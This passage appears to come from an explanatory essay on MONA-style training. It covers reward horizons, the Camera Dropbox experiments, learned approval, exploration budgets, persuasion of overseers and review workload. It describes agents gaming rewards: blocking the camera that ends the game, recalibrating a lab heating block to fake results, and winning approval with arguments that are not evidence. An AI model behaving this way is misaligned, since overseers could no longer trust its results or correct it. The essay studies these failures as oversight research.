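$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,a_j)+r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right].$$

The sum contains the immediate rewards for the present step and the next $M$ steps. The last term is the overseer's approval for the step after those, which replaces all later rewards. When $M$ is zero, this is essentially the MONA objective, except that the approval is for the following step. When $M$ covers the rest of the project, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike discounting, which only shrinks later rewards, this objective leaves out rewards beyond the next $M$ steps.

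Suppose the answer to the enzyme problem arrives one step after the freezing. With $M=1$, an agent that has tried freezing often enough in training would value it at about 5 points, using the earlier figures, while the head's estimate was −0.8. But recalibrating the heating block also brings its reward one step later, when the next sample goes in, so with the same horizon the agent is rewarded for this cheat.

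A longer horizon does not always help, even when nobody cheats. Lindner gave Filan an example with two paths of three steps each. The first path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts all three rewards takes the first path, and an agent that counts only the first reward does too, by luck. An agent that counts two rewards compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which ends in −100. A research project can also look bad before it succeeds, so a modest extension of the horizon could steer an agent away from it.

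### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested longer horizons in Camera Dropbox, a small game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns one point for each box it pushes in and loses a hundredth of a point per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn two points.

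The researchers simulated a good overseer by training a program to push in exactly one box. The approval for a move was the reward this program could expect to collect after that move. Blocking the camera didn't bring the program any closer to the hole, so it earned no extra approval.

An agent trained with MONA on this approval learned the intended behaviour and did not learn to cheat. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the cheat took few moves.

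They then added random errors to the approval. An agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task, but a longer horizon made it competent again because the real rewards made up for the faulty approval. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly five to 15 steps, counting the present one, still gave good behaviour without cheating, and that the errors did much less damage than he had expected. When the errors were very large, the agent cheated less if the researchers removed the approval, though it then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

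These errors were random, and Lindner thought systematic ones could be worse. He hoped that a longer horizon would make up for many of them, and that people would correct a bias once the agent showed them where it had led. The head of the enzyme laboratory could correct her bias only after seeing the surviving sample, so somebody would have to run the experiment first.

The game has a safe range of horizons because the honest solution is shorter than the cheat. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, they could lengthen the horizon further without the agent cheating. In the enzyme project the cheat is shorter, since recalibrating the block takes one step and is rewarded at the next heat test, while the answer took six steps. Any horizon long enough to reward the whole investigation would also reward the cheat, unless the laboratory prevents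 the cheat another way, such as with a second thermometer that the agent can't reach.

Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with the habit of always blocking the camera. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. An agent that had learned from outcomes to try treating proteins roughly would presumably lose that habit too, if its overseer kept giving rough treatment low ratings.

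### An overseer learned from data

The simulated overseer in Camera Dropbox was either perfect or perfect with errors added. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with one that had to learn what to approve. He trained two simple statistical models on moves sampled from recorded games, one to predict whether a game would end as intended and the other to predict whether it would end in cheating. A move's approval score was the first probability minus the second. This is close to delegating the judgement to a system that has learned from past projects.

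| Source of the agent's training signal | Games with cheating | Games played as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results released by Farquhar and colleagues, and the third from Heath's own pilot. In nearly nine games out of ten, his agent neither cheated nor did the task. He attributes this mainly to too little training, since his agent trained for several hundred times fewer steps than the others. He also ran most settings only once, and he warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent anything.

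So the pilot shows neither that learned approval is safe nor that it makes agents incompetent. With a million steps, the agent might learn the task, or it might find a flaw in the learned overseer and start cheating. Heath sees the same choice between safety and competence in automated science. He argues that an overseer who rewards statistical significance would encourage false discoveries, while one who checks only that the agent followed the registered plan may be too restrictive for it to discover anything.

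### A budget for exploration

The head can also approve a budget of time or money for exploration and let the agent choose the individual experiments. In one version, she approves a batch of experiments that the agent has fixed in advance. This is a single step in MONA's terms, because the agent cannot act on any result until the batch is finished.

The head may accept experiments in a batch that she would refuse one by one. Earlier, with one point subtracted for a week of bench time and 20 added for the answer, magnesium scored 0 and freezing −0.8. Suppose the technician can test six rough treatments side by side in the same week, and the head gives each an independent 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one leads to the answer is $1-0.99^6$, or 5.9 per cent. The batch scores about 0.2 and beats magnesium, although her estimate for freezing has not changed.

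However, an agent trained on her marks would instead propose six metals, each of which she gives a 5 per cent chance, because that batch scores higher, at 4.3. Grouping experiments spreads the cost but doesn't correct her preference for metals. To get freezing into the batch, she has to set a rule for choosing the experiments, such as the Haverford chemists' random choice among acceptable ingredients.

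In the other version, the agent receives the budget, as Astra did, and chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the last. This suits a project like the enzyme investigation, where each result changed what was worth trying next. But the head has to decide how to train the agent on the work it does within the budget. If she marks every experiment, the agent loses its freedom to choose them. If she marks the final result, the agent learns from outcomes over the whole budget and is again rewarded for recalibrating the heating block. If she doesn't mark this work, she doesn't encourage cheating in it, but the agent has to rely on whatever sense it already has of what is promising.

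The closest thing to an exploration budget in the MONA paper is a safe envelope, a set of limits within which an agent can act as it likes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent managing the workload in a data centre. They warn that envelopes are hard to build in the wider world because there are usually very many ways to bring about any result. Limits are easier to set for a laboratory bench with a fixed list of chemicals, a locked heating block and no internet access than for an agent's access to email.

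### Arguing for a strange step

The agent can also try to change the overseer's mind before she gives her mark, for example with a published report of a related protein that forms harmless clumps when frozen. To prefer freezing to magnesium, she has to raise her odds that freezing works from 1 to 99 (1 per cent) to better than 1 to 19 (5 per cent). That takes evidence more than 99/19, or about 5.2, times as likely to exist if freezing works as if it doesn't.

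If such reports existed for half of the enzymes that freezing protects and a twentieth of those it ruins, they would be ten times as likely for a protected enzyme. Her estimate should then rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which would make freezing the better choice.

An eloquent argument, by contrast, is no evidence if the agent could write an equally convincing one for a treatment that ruins the enzyme, and in that case her estimate should stay at 1 per cent. MONA still rewards the agent for persuading her within a single step, so training is likely to produce more such arguments.

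Giving weight only to evidence she can check protects her, but it favours ideas with published precedents, and a new concept has few. She can also use AI assistance when judging, which Lindner calls amplified oversight. For example, a second agent could be rewarded for finding faults in the first agent's case. Filan suggested that such help might let her accurately judge longer stretches of work. But, like the models that checked Schwartz's calculation, a critic built from a similar model may overlook the same faults.

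Overseers can also be too suspicious. Filan imagined an agent with an unusual business plan that a reliable simulator predicts will succeed. An overseer who marks the plan down because it looks weird will train a worse agent. The critics' argument depends on this kind of systematic error, and a well-founded fear of persuasion could produce it.

### Teaching the overseer

A machine could teach the overseer to judge a whole class of proposals better, instead of defending them one at a time. This kind of teaching has been tested in chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

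*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a method that searches AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns of activity that stand for a concept. The researchers kept the concepts that were new and that another AI could learn from examples. They then showed four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated each concept. Afterwards all four were better at finding the moves that AlphaZero would choose.

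This is the best evidence that an overseer can get better at judging which moves are promising by learning from a machine. The grandmasters learned to recognise a kind of position without having to reproduce AlphaZero's calculations, and an overseer who had learned to do that might approve moves she would once have marked down. If the same is true of Go, an agent trained on today's judgements would be able to reach some moves that an agent trained on the judgements of 2016 could not.

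Schut's team tested only four grandmasters and had already removed the concepts that another AI could not learn, so some of AlphaZero's knowledge may be much harder to pass on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its stronger play. Schut's team deliberately looked for unfamiliar concepts and the grandmasters learned some, so a concept far from human ones is not necessarily impossible to learn. But the lower accuracy suggests that a human teacher or translator would have more work to do with the deeper layers.

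Chess players also have good reason to trust AlphaZero, because the rules settle who won. A research agent that learned from the faulty heating block would teach, without any deception, that recalibrated equipment makes enzymes more stable, and its examples would all seem to confirm this. The head could guard against this error by learning from past experiments that other laboratories have repeated. Such teaching would let knowledge of past outcomes influence her marks, but it would not break MONA's rule, because she still would not know the outcome of the step she was judging.

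An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to teach her because the benefit would come in later marks, so someone in the laboratory has to arrange the lessons.

### Fifty hours of review a day

If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and the overseer spends 15 minutes on each, reviewing one day's proposals takes 50 hours, more than six people could do in an eight-hour day. If each judgement took 45 minutes, as in the paired comparisons of AI research ideas, the total would be 150 hours.

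Larger steps reduce the overseer's workload. If the agent groups its experiments into 20 plans of ten, and each plan takes half an hour to read, she needs ten hours. But she then judges ten experiments in the time she used to spend on two, so she is less likely to notice a promising or dangerous oddity.

When the ratings are used only for training, she can rate a sample and let a model learn to rate the rest. Rating one proposal in ten takes five hours a day. The model will also copy her systematic errors, and Heath's pilot is an early sign that approval good enough to teach a task may be hard to learn. Lindner told Filan that collecting approval would probably take more resources than MONA's simpler training saves. He also saw a saving, because the training rewards good first steps directly, which lets the agent spend more of its time exploring from promising positions.

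An overseer who must approve every step can't review only a sample, because the agent has to wait for an answer each time. She can instead sort the proposals and read only the unusual ones closely. If 190 routine proposals take a minute each and ten unusual ones take an hour each, she needs about 13 hours. The unusual proposals then take longest to get an answer, so an agent that has learned to value quick results will tend to avoid making them, even if she would have approved every one.
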